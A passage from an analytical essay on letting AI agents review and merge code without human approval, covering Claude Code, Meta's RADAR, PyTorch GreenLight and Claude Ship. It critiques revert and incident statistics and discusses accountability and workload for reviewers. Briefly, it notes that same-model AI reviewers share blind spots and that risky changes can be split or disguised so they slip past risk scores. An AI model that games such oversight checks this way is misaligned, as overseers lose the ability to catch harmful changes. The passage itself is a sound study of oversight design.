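6. The change goes first to Anthropic's employees, behind a switch that can turn it off, and then to users in steps. If something breaks, the team turns the switch off, writes a fix or reverts the change.

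Agents also do much of the work between these stages. In *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) says that an agent on the team commonly fixes failed checks, resolves merge conflicts and deals with reviewers' comments. An author who steps away may return to an updated pull request. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, more than any human reviewer would have tolerated.

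### What a falling revert rate leaves out

From June to September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product the process is built on, and they compare one period with another.

The number of reverted pull requests can rise even when the share reverted falls. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 50 of them (5%). If merges exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the team would have merged 2,000 in September and reverted 60 (3%). The actual number of reverts may have risen or fallen, because Anthropic reports only that merges more than doubled and that the share reverted fell by more than 40%.

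Counting reverts also misses many faults. The team can deal with a bad change by switching it off or writing a fix, and neither counts as a revert. As the switches get better, reverts should become rarer even if the code doesn't improve. The share reverted could also fall if agents split their work into smaller pull requests. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never lead to a revert. When Wang's article appeared on 15 October, the September changes had been in use for only two to six weeks, so some of their faults may not have shown up yet.

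The models probably also improved over the summer, so the figures can't show how much the review process contributed. To estimate that, the team could take changes that the classifier marks as needing no human review, send a random half of them to a human reviewer anyway, and count the faults found in each half over the next few months. If 2% of one half and 3% of the other were faulty, about 3,800 changes in each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, took in more than 30,000 changes a day in September, so there should be enough changes for this test.

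Another weakness is that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude, and reviewers built on the same model are likely to miss some of the same faults. If three reviewers each miss 20% of faults, only 0.8% get past all three when their misses are unrelated (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but 20% do when they all miss the same ones. The blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports 51 cases from the blogger's own logs in which a different model reviewed a change that Claude had passed. The other model found a serious bug in 29 of them. The sample is small, and there is no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might also have found some of those bugs.

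### What Meta merges without a person

Meta has published the most detailed account of risk-scaled approval. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system the company built because its reviewers were falling behind. Over a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and the average size of a human-written change roughly doubled, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

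RADAR treats a change differently depending on where it came from.

| Source of the change | Main conditions | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| A script that follows fixed rules, without AI | Someone has approved the script | Nothing for each change |
| An approved tool that uses AI to make edits | Low risk score; passes AI review | Can reject it during a delay before the merge |
| Meta's coding agent, following saved instructions | The same, plus 60 days without an incident under those instructions, few reverts and a daily limit | Can reject it during the delay |
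| An engineer | Among the safest 5% by default; passes AI review; the author meets rules on role and on-call duty | Reviews it after the merge, unless it passes stricter checks |

The risk score comes from a model that predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident in a live service. For the coding agent, the safest 20% of changes normally qualify, or the safest 50% if the instructions have a good record. The AI reviewer must then place every part of the change in a safe category, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security weakness sends the change to a person.

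Changes to open-source code and to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting, always go to a person. But units within Meta can adjust the thresholds, and one effectively ignores the risk score for changes made by automated tools and relies on the AI review.

### A fiftieth of the incidents

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Its changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes at Meta.

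Those are very good results, but RADAR gets the easy changes and people get the rest. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes then cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate relative to the flagged changes is

$$\frac{0.4/0.9}{0.6/0.1} \approx \frac{1}{13.5}$$

The score alone would produce this gap, even if review made no difference to either group. RADAR selects more narrowly than this and excludes sensitive code, so selection could explain much of the remaining difference. The results are good evidence that Meta can pick out safe changes, but they don't show that an AI reviewer catches as much as a person would on the same changes.

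The paper also appears to calculate both rates from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. A change that never merges can't be reverted, so counting such changes lowers the revert rate. If none of those 204,000 merged by another route, the revert rate among the changes RADAR merged would be just over half that of other changes, instead of a third.

Experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, although the footnote reporting this is rather unclear. That counts in RADAR's favour, but the experts were guessing about reviews that never happened.

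RADAR's effect on speed is unclear, because the paper reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", and a time can't fall by more than 100%. Vercel, which sells web hosting and AI development tools, gives clearer figures in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. It let an agent review and merge 58% of the pull requests in a repository that gets over 400 a week, and the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. The 42% left for people must have averaged no more than 26 hours (10.9 divided by 0.42), even if the agent's share merged instantly, so they probably didn't slow down.

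### GreenLight and Claude Ship

PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models, has adopted a version of RADAR. Its system, GreenLight, lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). In a May playbook, PyTorch (2026) had planned to limit these approvals to pull requests from maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files. It said the aim was to remove friction from easy reviews, not to lower the standard for merging.

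Under that plan, a person must still approve an outsider's change, however harmless it looks. That seems wise for a project that anyone can send code to, since an attacker would try to make a malicious change look routine. GreenLight first appeared in the public record in November, so it is too new to have a meaningful revert rate.

Anthropic's Claude Ship, which entered beta on 24 November, offers other companies something similar. KBY Technologies' *Claude Ship* describes a set of tools that review a pull request, fix problems in it and, if the team allows it, approve it under rules in a policy file. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) presents it as a way to shorten long review queues. If a team also writes its code with Claude, one company's models could write, review and approve the same change.

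### Who answers for a change that nobody approved?

The oldest argument for human approval is that an AI reviewer can't take responsibility for a change. If a change exposes customers' data, a person has to explain why it went in. But that person doesn't have to be the one who approved it.

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and their managers in the United States and Europe, with sponsorship from CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that if one agent wrote the code, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it, 48% of respondents would hold the person who requested the change accountable, and 14% the person who approved it. The Claude Code team has a similar rule, "You land it, you own it". PyTorch allows unreviewed AI code only in separate experimental repositories, and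 even there a named person must own it and review its overall design.

But people can't easily answer for code they don't understand. Only 26% of LeadDev's respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Most (58%) said they understood a change's intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. The other 74% weren't necessarily approving code blindly, since the 26% excludes anyone who was only fairly confident.

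In the same survey, 47% said their organisations had agents review the code those agents had written, while 82% said developers still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand. Both figures can be true because many teams use both AI and human review. The survey's sponsor sells independent AI review, so it has an interest in the first figure looking alarming.

In the same survey, 68% said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny, which is a reason to rate the risk of each change. But only 22% said their organisations tracked the defects that reached users, and 24% said they tracked no review measures. Without a count of defects, a team thinking of dropping human approval can't tell whether the changes it rates as low-risk really are. CodeRabbit, which merges most of its own low-risk changes without human review, records the defects that each engineer introduces.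 Engineers who merge risky changes without asking for a review must have a person review their work until their record improves.

### Fairness to the people who review

Open-source projects have another reason to require a person's approval. Anyone can generate a pull request in minutes and leave a volunteer to work out whether it is any good. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who found written policies on AI in only 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions, 51% require contributors to disclose AI use and 74% require human involvement.

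For ordinary AI-written code in its main repository, PyTorch expects authors to read every line. An author may let an agent fix small points but must check that it did. But PyTorch holds that a person who took the time to write a question deserves an answer from a person. The Claude Code team's habit of having an agent handle review comments before the author returns could conflict with that rule.

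*Who Pays the Review Cost?* appears to use the same survey of 239 practitioners as Rahman and colleagues' work on evidence. In the survey, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 60.7% saw low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as a problem. Before starting a review, 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. A vague, AI-written description made 64.9% more likely to postpone or skip a pull request. One respondent said, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output".

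These rules can be unfair to contributors too. In written answers, some reviewers said they had become blunter and taught less when a pull request looked AI-written. A newcomer who used AI carefully might therefore get less help than one who used none. Still, most respondents preferred to give suspected low-effort submissions some special handling rather than just close them.

Risk-scaled approval does little to help these volunteers directly. RADAR and GreenLight speed up changes from people and tools that a project already trusts, but the submissions that reviewers find most burdensome come from strangers, and a person still has to review them. Reviewers may at least have more time for those submissions.

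### What a team stops learning

Human approval is also supposed to spread knowledge of the code. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. That was probably true of most large programs before AI, so it is more useful to ask whether someone understands each part. PyTorch wants every area of its code to have an owner who understands it as a whole, and it plans a waiting period so that the owner can comment before anyone merges a change there.

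Adams and colleagues acknowledge that automatic approval gives up some of this learning. They report that the trade-off is worthwhile for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but that this may change as RADAR handles more. Their reasoning is sensible, since a colleague learns very little from reading the deletion of an unused function. Colleagues would miss more if teams began to merge new features with automatic approval.

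### When the risk rating is wrong

A classifier will sometimes rate a dangerous change as safe. In the earlier example, a score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of the harmful ones. If 50 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, the score would miss 20 of them.

| | Changes | Would cause an incident | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 1,000 | 30 | 1 in 33 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 20 | 1 in 450 |

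If reviewers' time is limited, there is a strong argument for scaling approval to risk. Reviewers would find over 13 times as many harmful changes by reading flagged changes as by spending the same hours on unflagged ones. A reviewer would have to read 450 unflagged changes, on average, to come across a harmful one, and might well approve it after hundreds of harmless ones. People who believe in approving every merge can still point to the 20 harmful changes that nobody would read.

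The argument is weaker when one mistake could be disastrous, because a broken button and a leaked database each count as one incident. Teams therefore combine the classifier with fixed rules that apply whatever its output, such as Meta's exclusions and the parts of Claude Code that always need a person's approval. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rights, databases and interfaces shared between teams should go to an engineer who owns that area. Authors could still get around a risk score, deliberately or not, by splitting one risky change into several small ones that each look safe. Checking a random sample of the unread changes would show how often this happens.

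### Does the argument carry over to documents?

Software teams can merge some changes unread because tests catch many faults and rollbacks limit the damage from the rest. Both safeguards are much weaker for documents. A program can find misspellings, dead links and totals that don't add up, but it can't test whether a paragraph still makes the point its author intended.

Low-risk edits are also harder to identify. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, a grammar correction reversed a student's conclusion, and a system that sorted edits by type would have put that correction in its safest category. Meta can set its thresholds using records of past incidents, but few organisations record the sentences an agent got wrong, so most would have to guess at a threshold.

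People can roll back a change to a document until someone sends it. An agent that tidies internal meeting notes without approval does little harm, but people who receive a signed contract or a mass email may act on it before a correction arrives. Some safeguards from software could still help. Scheduling an email gives people time to stop it, like the delay before RADAR merges an automated change. A newsletter can go to a few subscribers first, though this doesn't work for a contract with one recipient.

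For documents, it makes sense to require approval mainly before sending, rather than for each edit. A team could let an agent make routine edits to the survey plan without asking, as long as a person reads the plan before it goes to the households. That person should see a comparison with the last version that someone read in full, because a reversed conclusion or a wrong end date is easy to miss in familiar text.
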